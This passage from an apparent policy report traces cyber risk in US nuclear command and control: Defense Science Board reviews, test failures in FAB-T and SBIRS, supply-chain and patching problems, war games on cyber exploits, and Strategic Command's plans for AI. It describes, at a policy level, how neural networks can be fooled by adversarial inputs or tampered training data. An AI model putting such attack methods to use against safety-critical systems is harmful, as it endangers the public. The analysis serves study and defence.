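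Four later reviews left more of a public record. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the defense secretary, wrote two of them, *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) and *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017). In 2018 GAO (by then renamed the Government Accountability Office) reported on the cybersecurity of new weapons, and the Pentagon's inspector general reported on the suppliers of Air Force space programs. Borja describes both 2018 reports.

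| Review | What it covered | Were nuclear systems included? | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's review, ordered in 2010 | Land-based missiles | Yes, but no submarines or bombers | Its existence and subject |
| Defense Science Board, 2013 | Military computer systems in general, from briefings | Yes, as one topic among many | An unclassified report |
| Defense Science Board, 2017 | How to deter cyberattacks, from briefings | Yes, as a main subject of its advice | An unclassified report |
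| GAO, 2018 | Tests of new weapon systems | Yes, according to its authors | General findings, with no weapon named |
| Inspector general, 2018 | Suppliers to Air Force Space Command | Yes, two named programs | A heavily redacted report |

### The Defense Science Board in 2013

James Gosler, the Sandia engineer, helped lead both of the board's studies. Twenty-four members worked on the first for 18 months and heard more than 50 briefings. That study became public at the end of February 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *Study Sees Cyber Risk for U.S. Arsenal*.

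The board sorted attackers into six tiers. Those in the lowest two use known vulnerabilities. The middle two have the money and skill to discover new ones. The top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating vulnerabilities in otherwise well-protected systems, for example by tampering with parts before delivery. The board thought only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, could operate at that level, and it concluded that no one could defend with confidence against such attackers.

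The board's most vivid evidence came from military exercises against much weaker opponents. Small red teams, experts who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, had used tools from the internet to disrupt US forces so badly that the organizers typically had to start again without the cyberattack. These exercises involved American forces in general, and the board did not report that a red team had broken into a nuclear system.

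The board reported that most nuclear systems had never had an end-to-end assessment against a top-tier attacker. An Air Force study in 2007 had looked at parts of the problem for ICBMs, but it was incomplete. The board therefore asked for immediate action to find out whether the nuclear deterrent could survive such an attack. It still expected deterrence to hold for the foreseeable future, reasoning that the few countries able to mount such an attack had much to lose and that the United States could work out who was responsible.

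Later writers have sometimes made this sound more definite than it was. The foreword to *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, quotes the board's warning that commanders could lose trust in their information and their ability to control US forces. The foreword applies the warning to nuclear weapons and adds the danger of false warnings of attack. In the board's summary, the passage describes a full-scale war with a major power and concerns guns, bombs, food and fuel as well as missiles. Extending the warning to nuclear forces is reasonable because they also depend on computers, but the board had not tested the point.

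The board's main nuclear recommendation was that Strategic Command ensure the "availability" of NC3 and of the missiles, submarines and bombers. Availability is the "always" half of the always/never requirement, and ensuring it does not necessarily protect against false orders or warnings.

### The official answer, and the board's advice in 2017

The government acknowledged the threat but did not say the system had been compromised. In testimony quoted by Dunnmon, Admiral Haney said the aging NC3 system still met its purpose but that the risk to its mission was growing. The Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018 called NC3 "assured and effective" but listed data integrity among the challenges the administration was working on. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer replied that such a statement could at best be true of a single moment. They also noted that no one had publicly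 disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system.

Neither side could prove its case in public. The absence of a known attack is some evidence of good defenses, but a careful intruder would try to leave no trace, and the most thorough assessment was secret. The board's second study, published in February 2017, proposed a way to settle the question inside the government. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy already reported each year to the President and Congress on whether the nuclear weapons would work. The board wanted the commander of Strategic Command to make a similar yearly statement about cyberattack, giving a degree of confidence and the technical reasons for it. Congress has since required annual cyber assessments.

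It also proposed a permanent red team under the director of the National Security Agency. The team would imitate Russia and China, examine suppliers and insiders as well as remote attacks, and test planned systems before the Pentagon bought them. Above all, it had to be independent of whoever ran the system under test. The board modeled the team on the Navy's security program for its missile submarines, which had kept a skilled staff looking for future threats for decades.

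The board recommended protecting a "thin line" of nuclear, conventional and cyber forces well enough to survive the worst attack, because protecting everything to that standard was not feasible. It also advised that new nuclear systems "should not be networked by default", since each connection gives an attacker another possible way in.

An article in Government Executive (2018) argued that North Korea could undermine US deterrence merely by credibly threatening to hack a nuclear system, because a country that cannot be sure of its response deters no one. The board, by contrast, judged that the United States does not need complete confidence to deter an attack, and should concentrate on reducing an enemy's confidence that it could disable US forces. The board's argument is stronger, because an attacker who is wrong about having disabled the American arsenal faces nuclear retaliation, so even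 a fairly small chance of being wrong should weigh heavily. But this reasoning applies to deliberate attacks and not to false warnings, where the danger is that American leaders misplace confidence in their own data.

### What testers found in nuclear equipment

Public test results for particular nuclear systems are scarce, but Borja collects several. One set covers FAB-T, a family of satellite terminals that the military designed to carry war plans and emergency messages to nuclear and other forces. In operational tests in 2015, nuclear emergency messages sent through the terminals sometimes failed to arrive or arrived corrupted. The testers traced substantial problems to the terminals' hardware and software, and criticized the program's method for predicting how many faults remained. A year later the method had improved, but the terminals failed too often to be tested realistically.

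Although no attacker was involved, the corrupted messages are a direct example of lost integrity in nuclear communications, because the output text differed from the input. Because crews check codes, a garbled message would be more likely to make them miss a real order than obey a false one. The terminals were also still in testing, which is meant to catch such problems.

The second set concerns the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the satellites and ground stations that detect missile launches. Documents released in 2016 showed that testers had cybersecurity concerns and that no one had ever completed vulnerability assessments or penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. Most of the other results are secret. The satellites supply one of the two independent kinds of evidence, known as dual phenomenology, that protect against false warnings, so an untested computer system there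 matters more than one in an ordinary office.

GAO's 2018 report covered many more weapons but in less detail. Testers with fairly simple tools had taken control of weapon systems and mostly gone unnoticed, in part because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. GAO confirmed to the *New York Times* that the report included nuclear systems, but did not say which ones or whether testers had taken control of any of them. The report is strong evidence that the Pentagon had a general problem building secure weapons. It suggests that security problems in nuclear systems were more likely, since many of the same organizations buy and test them, but it cannot show how serious those problems were.

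### Does age protect old equipment?

Officers responsible for nuclear forces often answered such worries by saying their equipment was too old to hack. In 2016 GAO reported that part of the nuclear force still depended on computer technology more than fifty years old and used 8-inch floppy disks. The Pentagon planned to replace the system by the end of fiscal 2017, but the disks stayed in use until 2019.

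The officers' answer has some merit, because very old computers have few connections to anything else. Floppy disks are hard to obtain and hold little, so unwanted code has less room to hide among other files. Computers also do not run programs from them automatically, as they may with newer media. Few outsiders have had a chance to study the hardware. The Defense Science Board itself saw value in "retro tech", its term for electromechanical devices, as one element in a deliberately varied system.

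An undated article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defense and foreign policy, makes the wider case for isolation, pointing out that nuclear communications do not link to the outside and that layers of physical security surround the weapons. An attack would therefore probably require a state's resources, in the billions of dollars, which rules out terrorists and even very gifted hackers. This agrees with the board's tiers. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that states would be interested in access to an enemy's NC3 because it offers intelligence in peacetime and a way to weaken the enemy's nuclear forces in war.

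Isolation has also failed in practice. In 2008 a computer worm infected the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks, which had no connection to the internet. Officials think an authorized user brought it in on a flash drive, against the rules, and the Pentagon banned such drives for more than a year. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose computers were air-gapped. Neither case involved a US nuclear weapons system, but together they show that an air gap depends on the behavior of everyone who carries data across it, including people who mean no harm.

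Floppy disks can carry malware, and criminals used them to distribute the first known ransomware in 1989. Old electromechanical machines can also be compromised. Starting in the late 1970s, Soviet agents altered 16 IBM Selectric typewriters in American diplomatic offices in Moscow and Leningrad so that they transmitted every keystroke. According to the Defense Science Board, the United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service told it.

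The most telling evidence comes from Pentagon testers who examined military systems that were several decades old and widely believed to be safe from modern attacks. They found later additions, outside the original design and security plan, that might let an attacker in. Their reports, which Borja quotes, contain little about nuclear systems in particular. But the finding undermines the argument that age protects systems in general, because hardly anything stays in service for fifty years without modification. A system that looks old to its operator may still contain a modern part that no one has tested together with the rest.

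Old equipment can fail without an attacker, as it did in the Warren outage, which occurred in a computer where the same type of fault had appeared twelve years earlier. Spare parts also become hard to find, and engineers may not know how to judge a machine against standards written after its installation. The Pentagon inspector general's *Air Force Leadership Action is Required to Sustain the Minuteman III* (2014) examined the support equipment for ICBMs, and its title gives the main conclusion.

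Having few connections and a design simple enough for people to inspect therefore protects a system, while age adds very little. Old systems often have both features, and new ones could too if designers gave up some convenience. The Defense Science Board treated age as a weakness to contain when it recommended separating old systems that the Pentagon cannot maintain promptly from its main network and putting them behind firewalls.

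### Commercial parts and their suppliers

Replacing old machines brings commercial parts into the nuclear force, which traditionally used components made only for it. Those components were expensive and took years to develop. Commercial chips and software cost less, do more and need less initial testing.

Commercial parts also come with less information. A manufacturer may not document the safety standards behind a product, or may have designed it for conditions unlike those in a missile silo. Buyers can specify how a custom part should fail, but they usually have to accept a commercial part as it is sold to millions of other customers.

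The supply chain creates a second problem. Companies may design a chip in one country, make it in another and assemble the finished device in a third, and someone could alter it along the way. Borja describes hidden features as almost impossible to detect once installed. The Defense Science Board found in 2013 that counterfeit parts had already entered military systems widely through commercial suppliers. Counterfeiters usually intend fraud, but a counterfeit part shows that the buyer did not know where it came from, and a saboteur could exploit the same ignorance. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer add that many digital parts are made outside secure factories.

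In a 2018 report, the inspector general found that three Air Force Space Command programs had not followed certain procedures for managing the risk from suppliers. Two of them are closely connected to launch control: SBIRS, which supplies warnings, and FAB-T, which carries orders. The inspector general concluded that an adversary had an opportunity to sabotage important hardware or software. The public version does not report that anyone did so, and the redactions make it hard to judge how wide the opportunity was. In the essay *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, Blair had called for better control of the nuclear supply chain and a comprehensive examination of the threat.

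Parts that no one has tampered with can still share a flaw. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in the way almost all modern processors speed up their work. Software updates reduced the danger but did not remove it, and customers could not simply switch to safer chips because almost none were available. Shared flaws like this make duplicate computers a weaker safeguard for a nuclear system. Two computers from different makers look independent, but if both contain the same kind of processor, one flaw may affect both, much like the shared software in the earlier example of two warning sensors. In 2017 the board had proposed deliberately varying the equipment, with backup systems of different designs and parts from different suppliers.

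### Why known flaws stay open

Commercial products need regular updates, which the ICBM force is badly placed to install because its maintenance is tightly scheduled. The average number of known, unrepaired flaws equals the number discovered each year multiplied by the average number of years between discovery and repair. If researchers published twelve relevant flaws a year (an invented figure), each additional year of delay would add twelve unrepaired flaws to that average.

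| Time to repair each flaw | Average number of known flaws still open |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | About 0.5 |
| 3 months | 3 |
| 1 year | 12 |
| 3 years | 36 |

These flaws are more dangerous than undiscovered ones in one respect, because even the board's lowest tier of attackers can use published vulnerabilities. WannaCry, the malicious program that crippled parts of Britain's National Health Service, spread through computers that lacked an available Microsoft update. An isolated missile computer is much harder to reach than a hospital's, and an attacker would still need a working exploit for the published flaw. But an unpatched computer relies entirely on isolation, which can fail, as the 2008 worm infection of Pentagon networks showed.

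Faster updating has its own risks. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found in 2015 that late fixes to military equipment often cause new problems where parts connect, because engineers do not foresee all of a change's effects. A hurried update to a launch system could do more harm than the flaw it removes.

The best solution is to build systems with fewer flaws to begin with. In a 2012 survey of research on aircraft and similar systems, the Software Engineering Institute found that most errors are introduced during design but found only in later testing, and that they cost more to correct the longer they remain. GAO made the same point about weapons in 2018, when new nuclear systems were still in design and changes were cheapest. The options for equipment already in the field are slower and less satisfying. The military can limit its connections, keep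 spare units so that technicians can test an update before installing it, and record which known flaws remain and who has accepted the risk.

### Later findings

By 2021 awareness was no longer the main problem. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes a large gap between what officials knew about cyber risk and the repairs under way. The same year, GAO reported that three of the five weapon programs it examined had signed contracts without cybersecurity requirements. Contractors have little reason to build in protection that the customer hasn't asked for, and adding it later means paying for a contract change.

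In 2022 GAO found that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that develops and maintains the warheads, had not fully adopted basic practices for managing cyber risk. The gaps were widest in the computers that run factory equipment. The agency had most of the practices in place for the weapons' digital components but had not yet written a risk strategy for them.

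## First warnings about deep learning, 2018 to 2023

The reviews of the 2010s dealt with software that people had written line by line. By 2018, researchers were asking what would change if parts of NC3 learned their behavior from data, or if an attacker used AI. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops that the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, held in May and June 2017. The nuclear specialists and AI researchers who attended considered the years up to 2040. They agreed that AI could seriously weaken nuclear stability but disagreed about how.

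Discussions of the subject often treated three separate concerns as one. AI used in the launch system, for example to sort sensor data or advise commanders, could fail. AI could help an enemy find flaws in launch control, even if the system itself contained no AI. AI could also influence what leaders believe in a crisis, such as whether their missiles would still receive an order. These concerns need different remedies. Banning AI from NC3 would prevent AI failures there, but it would not stop an enemy from using AI to search for flaws, or a president from fearing that the enemy had found one.

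In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) expected AI components to change nuclear command and control little in the near term. They reasoned that older automation already did much of the work, that rule-based software could automate more of it, and that machine-learning systems were too unpredictable. Interest has grown since, and Strategic Command now wants AI to support its work, with people still making the launch decision.

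The early studies covered AI less as a tool for finding software flaws. Geist and Lohn discuss hacking mainly as something an enemy might do to an AI system. This is probably the area that has changed most, because AI models can now find serious flaws in real software. The evidence about what leaders believe still comes from games and surveys.

### How a learned component can fail

Engineers can usually trace an error in ordinary software to the rule that caused it, but a neural network has no such rules to read. During training, the network produces an answer for each example, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's numbers so that its next answer is closer to the right one. After enough examples the network may work very well, but what it has learned is spread across a huge set of these numbers.

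A neural network may fail on an input unlike its training examples. This is a serious problem for missile warning because satellites have recorded plenty of tests and space launches but never a nuclear attack, so designers would have to rely on simulations and exercises. Geist and Lohn point out that human officers have no experience of a nuclear attack either.

Officers can, however, judge whether a warning makes sense. In September 1983 a Soviet warning computer reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had no other information that could settle whether the report was true. He told his superiors it was false, partly because he thought no one would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Boulanin and colleagues note that machine learning systems lack this kind of common sense.

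Training data can also be wrong, either because someone has tampered with it or because it never represented real conditions. A network trained on bad data may pass most tests and fail only in certain cases. The integrity of a warning system that uses machine learning would therefore depend on data collected years before it entered service, as well as on the messages passing through it once in use.

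Some inputs can mislead a network even when it has learned from good data. In image recognition, changes too small for a person to see can make a program label a lion as a car, because the program responds to statistical patterns among pixels, which may not match what people recognize as a lion. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, wrote that training a network on such altered inputs reduced the problem but that no one knew how to eliminate it. Geist and Lohn wrote that an enemy that merely believed it could fool a warning system might be more willing to strike first.

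Dual phenomenology might also give less protection if similar neural networks interpreted the infrared and radar data. The networks might make the same errors even when the sensors do not, as with the shared software in the earlier example.

The last difficulty is that a network's decision may be impossible to trace. In June 1980 investigators traced the false data to one device. If a neural network raised a false alarm, engineers might know its input and output but not why it produced that output. Researchers have since learned to interpret some of what happens inside networks, but they still cannot fully explain how a large one reaches an answer.

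People may also trust an AI's answer too much. Horowitz and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to surrender one's own judgment to a machine. This bias could let an AI adviser affect a launch decision even if it had no connection to the missiles. Some participants at the RAND workshops could not imagine leaders letting a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, but others could, and younger participants seemed more comfortable with the idea. Geist and Lohn worried that AI's success at everyday tasks, such as planning a driving route, would lead people to place unwarranted trust in it in nuclear war.

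Horowitz and colleagues concluded that deep learning was not mature enough to operate without human control in nuclear work, and they expected cautious government agencies to adopt it slowly. They distinguished it from older automation, which follows rules written by experts. Nuclear operations had used that kind of automation for decades, and it often made them more reliable when conditions stayed predictable, as autopilots do for airliners.

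### Two counts from 2020

C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military technology, reported that analysts at Technology for Global Security, a research group, had tried to estimate how much of the nuclear system AI might enter. They used public information to identify about 99 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and judged that about 39 of them (roughly 39%) were plausible candidates for deep learning. The candidates included equipment that processes signals or transmits voice and data, where the analysts thought deep learning could make communications more accurate.

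The authors then applied the same percentage to 240 systems, the highest estimate of the size of NC3, and arrived at more than 93. That step assumes that the 141 systems the analysts had not identified resembled the 99 they had. The total could range from 39, if none of the others were suitable, to 180, if all were. The article does not give the criteria for a plausible candidate. It says that no one designing the next generation of NC3 had announced plans to use deep learning in these systems. The 39% is a judgment about where the technology might be useful, not a forecast.

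Dumbacher and Stoutland (2020) surveyed the government's plans in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. They examined budget requests for fiscal years 2020 and 2021 and interviewed 17 experts, and James Gosler was one of their consultants. The survey covered 46 programs, including bombers, submarines, warheads and communications.

| Organization | Programs examined | Adding or upgrading digital parts | Adding automation or machine learning |
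|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 25 | 23 | 4 |
| Space Force | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Navy | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Department of Energy | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 41 (89%) | 11 (24%) |

The 24% includes very different programs. One was an automatic switch that moves Minuteman sites to backup power, a simple job that has no effect on launch controls. Another was FORGE, a ground system for new missile-warning satellites, which was to use machine learning to process warning data quickly. Dumbacher and Stoutland considered the switch low-risk but wrote that a false alarm from a warning system could be catastrophic if no one understood its cause.

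The count is also incomplete because many NC3 upgrades did not appear as separate programs in the budget documents. The Department of Energy published less than the military did, so the zero in its row may partly reflect missing information.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, strongly favored AI across the department but said of nuclear command and control that "there is one area where I pause". Dumbacher and Stoutland took this to rule out an AI-controlled launch system, and they found no plan for one. But the budget requests did include machine learning for narrower jobs in and around NC3. A promise to keep AI out of launch decisions could still allow it in the software that prepares information for them.

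### How a belief can destabilize a crisis

Lohn and Geist (2018) argued in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability* that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon. Their RAND study gives the example of mobile missiles, which Russia and China move to make them hard to find. Even with good tracking, a mobile launcher is hard to hit because it can drive away while the attacking missile is in flight. But a government that thought American AI had solved this problem might build more weapons, or feel pressure in a crisis to use its missiles before losing them. Lohn and Geist suggest that a capability that almost works could therefore be more dangerous than a fully working one.

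A suspected weakness in launch control could have a similar effect. If intelligence officers told a president that an enemy could cut the links to the country's missiles, the president would have to decide whether to rely on those links. That would be true even if the report was wrong or the enemy never acted on it, in which case every order would still get through.

One response is to launch early, while orders still reach the crews. Another, known as predelegation, is to let lower-ranking commanders launch on their own authority if they lose contact. The president could also have a machine order retaliation. Predelegation and automation both protect the "always" half of the always/never requirement but weaken the "never" half, because they remove a check that depends on the president.

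In 1985, the Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear launch process with a system called Perimetr, known in the West as Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, if it detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and could not communicate with the military leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the United States did not build an equivalent because it feared a malfunction.

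An enemy's belief that it has an advantage is also dangerous. An exploit stops working if the other side repairs the flaw, so a government that has one may want to use it before that happens. If the exploit would disable an opponent's nuclear forces only temporarily, the government may also want to attack those forces with aircraft or missiles before they recover.

### The war game

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested these ideas with 580 players in 115 teams. They ran the game online and at places including the Naval War College, Sandia, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Around 15% called themselves cyber experts and 16% nuclear experts.

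Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded the team's country, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams chose from sixteen kinds of action and explained their plans in writing.

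The organizers randomly assigned teams to have a cyber exploit, a vulnerability, both, or neither, and varied nothing else. The exploit would probably stop the neighbor from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown period. Teams with the vulnerability learned that the neighbor had an equivalent exploit against them.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Chose nuclear attack, second scenario |
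|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team chose nuclear attack in the first scenario, and only teams with an exploit did so in the second. If the groups were about equal in size, each had fewer than thirty teams, so 21% was about six teams and 11% about three. The gap between those two groups could easily be chance. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is less likely to be chance. If having an exploit made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 500 chance that all nine nuclear attacks came from the half of the teams that had one.

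Teams that knew only of their own vulnerability mostly became more cautious. Many of their players said they doubted their nuclear weapons would work. No team's written plan gave fear of its vulnerability as a reason for nuclear attack. This counts against the common prediction that a weakness in NC3 pushes leaders to strike first.

Some of the same teams also planned to give launch authority to lower commanders or to automate retaliation. One team that had both an exploit and a vulnerability told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3. Under such an order, a fault that looked like hacking could start a nuclear war. The 2010 missile outage might have looked like hacking if it had happened during a crisis.

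Players also had more confidence in their own exploit than in the enemy's, although the organizers had described both in nearly identical words. In the second scenario, more than 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. Schneider and colleagues concluded that misplaced confidence was more dangerous than fear. Of the 43 teams whose plans explicitly included attacks on the neighbor's nuclear forces, 39 relied on a cyber exploit.

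### What the game can't establish

The game shows how people reacted to a weakness the organizers had invented, so it is not evidence that such a weakness exists in American launch control. Schneider and colleagues deliberately imagined the worst case, and they say such a powerful exploit is unlikely unless a country has a very centralized system with few backups. The US system has many backups, although some can share a fault.

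The game was also simpler than any real crisis. The two states were equally strong, and the game did not explicitly include allies. No live opponent responded to the teams' moves, which made the results easier to compare but meant that teams did not have to deal with the consequences of a response. Players also knew that their decisions would not kill anyone. The percentages therefore cannot be treated as probabilities of nuclear war. The comparison between groups is more informative because all of them played under the same artificial conditions.

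The game is only indirectly relevant to AI, because the exploit could have come from another source and the game did not test what happens when AI produces one. If AI makes exploits easier to find, or if leaders believe it does, more governments might behave like the teams that had one.

Simply knowing that a rival uses AI may matter much less. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran crisis games with people who had at least ten years of national security experience. The organizers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on strategy. This is compatible with the results of Schneider and colleagues, because their players learned of a specific way to disable nuclear forces, which is more alarming than learning that a rival has adopted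 a technology.

A later study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), tested whether automation could make nuclear threats more believable. It surveyed members of the British Parliament and two samples of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. Some respondents read that a machine would carry out Russia's nuclear threat, and others read that people would. All three surveys gave some evidence that automated threats were more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent. If the effect is real, governments have a reason to want a system that most experts consider reckless. Two American writers had already called for a US Dead Hand in 2019.

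Researchers have also begun running nuclear war games with AI models as the players. War on the Rocks criticized commentators for drawing sweeping and opposite conclusions from one of these games. Such a game can show how a particular model responds to a scenario, but it is poor evidence of what a president would do.

### The early case for defenders

Several of the same researchers thought AI could also make nuclear systems safer. Better analysis of warning data could reduce false alarms or identify a real attack sooner. Either would give leaders more time to think, which Horowitz and colleagues listed among the possible benefits of automation. Geist and Lohn thought that reliable warning could also ease the pressure to launch before missiles arrive. They expected the most dangerous period to come just after AI made something new possible, before people had learned its limits. In time, a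 system might still make mistakes, but fewer than the people it assisted.

That argument depends on testing, and Boulanin and colleagues found that no reliable method existed for verifying that learned systems were safe. It is hard to show that a system is better than people at recognizing an event that has never happened. The argument is stronger for sorting the thousands of harmless events that satellites detect each year, because engineers can check the answers against what happened.

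The argument for using machine learning in cyber defense is more practical. Networks produce too much data for people to watch, and machine learning is good at spotting unusual patterns. Dumbacher and Stoutland found Navy documents that proposed using it to respond faster to malicious activity on networks, including those that serve NC3. Other plans called for automated tools that would find and repair flaws, or run red-team tests and train staff at the same time. An error in such a tool would usually matter less than an error in missile warning, provided the tool could not shut down a link that crews needed.

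Defenders have an advantage because they can study their own code and equipment openly, while an outsider has to guess at much of it. But finding a flaw helps only if someone repairs it. If AI doubled the rate at which defenders found flaws, the average number of known flaws awaiting repair would also double unless they halved the repair time. They would still be better off knowing, since an attacker with similar tools might find the same flaws. The ICBM force has a tight maintenance schedule, so faster discovery would make slow repair the main problem there.

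## New digital systems and AI in nuclear command, 2024 to 2026

Repairs are slow partly because the equipment is old, and the Pentagon is now replacing much of it. The Minuteman III has been on alert for 55 years, according to *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026), Senate testimony by the general who commands the Air Force's bombers and ICBMs. The new systems will depend more on software and share more data, and US Strategic Command wants AI to do some of the work.

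### What the Pentagon is replacing

NC3, including early warning, may cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. That total covers old equipment as well as new. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) puts modernization at $79 billion, so the other $75 billion or so presumably goes to running and maintaining systems. NC3 is one reason the ten-year forecast for all nuclear forces rose from $756 billion in 2023 to $946 billion in 2025, Landay reported for Reuters.

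Most of the entries below come from the Congressional Research Service. Davis describes the ICBM program, and *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, covers the ground system for warning satellites.

| In use now | Replacement | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III missiles and their ground facilities | Sentinel missiles, with new command centers at the three missile bases | The Air Force has restructured the program and planned its first major construction work, a pilot project, for summer 2026 |
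| SBIRS warning satellites | Next-Gen OPIR, then larger numbers of satellites in lower orbits | In development |
| Ground system for warning satellites | FORGE | The Space Force announced a contract award in May 2025 |
| AEHF communications satellites | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | In development, with $1.3 billion requested for fiscal 2026 |
| E-4B flying command post | E-4C | Sierra Nevada Corporation won the contract in April 2024 |
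| E-6B, which relays orders to submarines and can launch ICBMs from the air | E-130J for the submarine work; undecided for the rest | The Navy is upgrading the E-6B to fly until fiscal 2038 |

Few of the new systems have firm delivery dates. GAO suggested in June 2025 that some NC3 programs might face cost and schedule problems. Congress has withheld some Air Force funding until the service explains how it will replace the airborne command post, the part of the E-6B's work that has no chosen successor.

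Davis gave several milestones for Sentinel but no date for the first operational missile. An October 2025 memorandum allows the Air Force to field the system in increments. The first increment must be fully certified, and later ones will add capability until the system meets all its requirements. This should bring new missiles into service sooner, but engineers will keep changing the system after crews have begun to rely on it, and every change will need testing.

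Meanwhile, the Minuteman has to stay in service. Davis reported that 98% of the missiles were ready for use, but listed 410 cases in which aging parts could affect their availability. The Air Force will have to operate the Minuteman and its replacement at the same time for a while, and in December 2025 it commissioned RAND to study how many people that would take.

### From separate machines to a network

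Many parts of NC3 began as single-purpose analog equipment. Hays expects digital replacements to be faster and to work together more easily, but also to bring software and supplier risks that the old equipment either didn't have or had in a different form.

More code creates more places for mistakes, and more suppliers mean the Pentagon has to check more companies' work, which its space programs were already failing to do adequately in 2018. Two connected systems may also misread each other's data even if each works correctly on its own. The number of possible pairs among *n* systems is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so 10 systems have 45 possible pairs, and 250 systems, the recent estimate for all of NC3, have 31,125. Designers will connect only a small fraction of these pairs, but the number of combinations to test can still grow much faster than the number of systems.

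Hays sees particular danger where old equipment connects to new digital parts, as it often will during the many years of replacement. The commander of Strategic Command has led the NC3 enterprise since 2018, but several other organizations still buy and run parts of it, so it may be unclear which one is responsible for a fault between two systems.

Digital equipment also offers protection that the old machines lacked. With modern cryptography, a sender can attach a short code calculated from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if the message has been changed, the codes almost certainly won't match. If the code is 128 bits long, a random change has about a 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> (roughly 1 in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>) chance of passing. Davis said the Air Force was fielding new low-frequency radio receivers compatible with new cryptographic standards.

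Such a code protects a message only after the computer has calculated the code. If the faulty NORAD device of June 1980 had also attached such codes, every false message would have passed the check. To catch the errors, engineers would have had to protect the data before it reached the device.

Networked equipment can also log its activity in detail, which makes odd behavior easier to spot and faults easier to trace. Technicians may be able to repair software from one place instead of visiting every site, so known flaws would be fixed sooner. But a bad update sent to every site at once could disable all of them, so it is safer to update a few first and keep the old version ready to restore.

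The Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System, one of the new programs, merges several older planning systems into a single tool that people can use together in real time, according to Davis. Planners will no longer have to reconcile conflicting copies of the same data, but they will still need an independent source to check the shared data against, as warning officers did in June 1980.

Digital replacement should help most against failures engineers already understand, such as altered messages and slow repairs. But the added complexity creates failures that no one has foreseen, which is a good reason to keep a few simple, separate links alongside the network. One could be a digital communications network Davis mentioned that does not rely on satellites.

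### What Strategic Command wants from AI

Officials have become much more open about wanting AI in nuclear command. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology. By 2025, Strategic Command was telling Congress it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

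General Anthony Cotton, who led the command until late 2025, explained what this meant in talks quoted in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025). Cotton wanted AI to sort terabytes of data that would otherwise go unused, process intelligence and track the condition of US forces. He also wanted faster planning, so that he could answer a president's request for new options in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours.

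During a missile attack, a plan that takes two hours to make would come too late. Faster planning could give the president a better option than the prepared plans, perhaps a more limited one. But the staff, who can study a prepared plan for months, would have very little time to check one made in two minutes.

Other officers described uses for AI in communications. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure route for an order, because a human operator could not tell which of many paths an enemy had compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance and to identify trends in cybersecurity data.

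Neuman also said that people must stay involved because AI is only as good as its data, and corrupted data could mislead it. But if operators can't judge which route is safe, they can't check the AI's choice either. Routing may still be a reasonable job for AI, because crews check an order's codes whichever route it takes. A poor choice of route would mainly threaten availability, by delaying or losing a real order, and sending it by several routes at once would reduce that risk.

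The officers ruled out letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. Cotton said Strategic Command would never have a machine like the WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the Air Force said the President would always make the decision, and told anyone worried about it not to be concerned.

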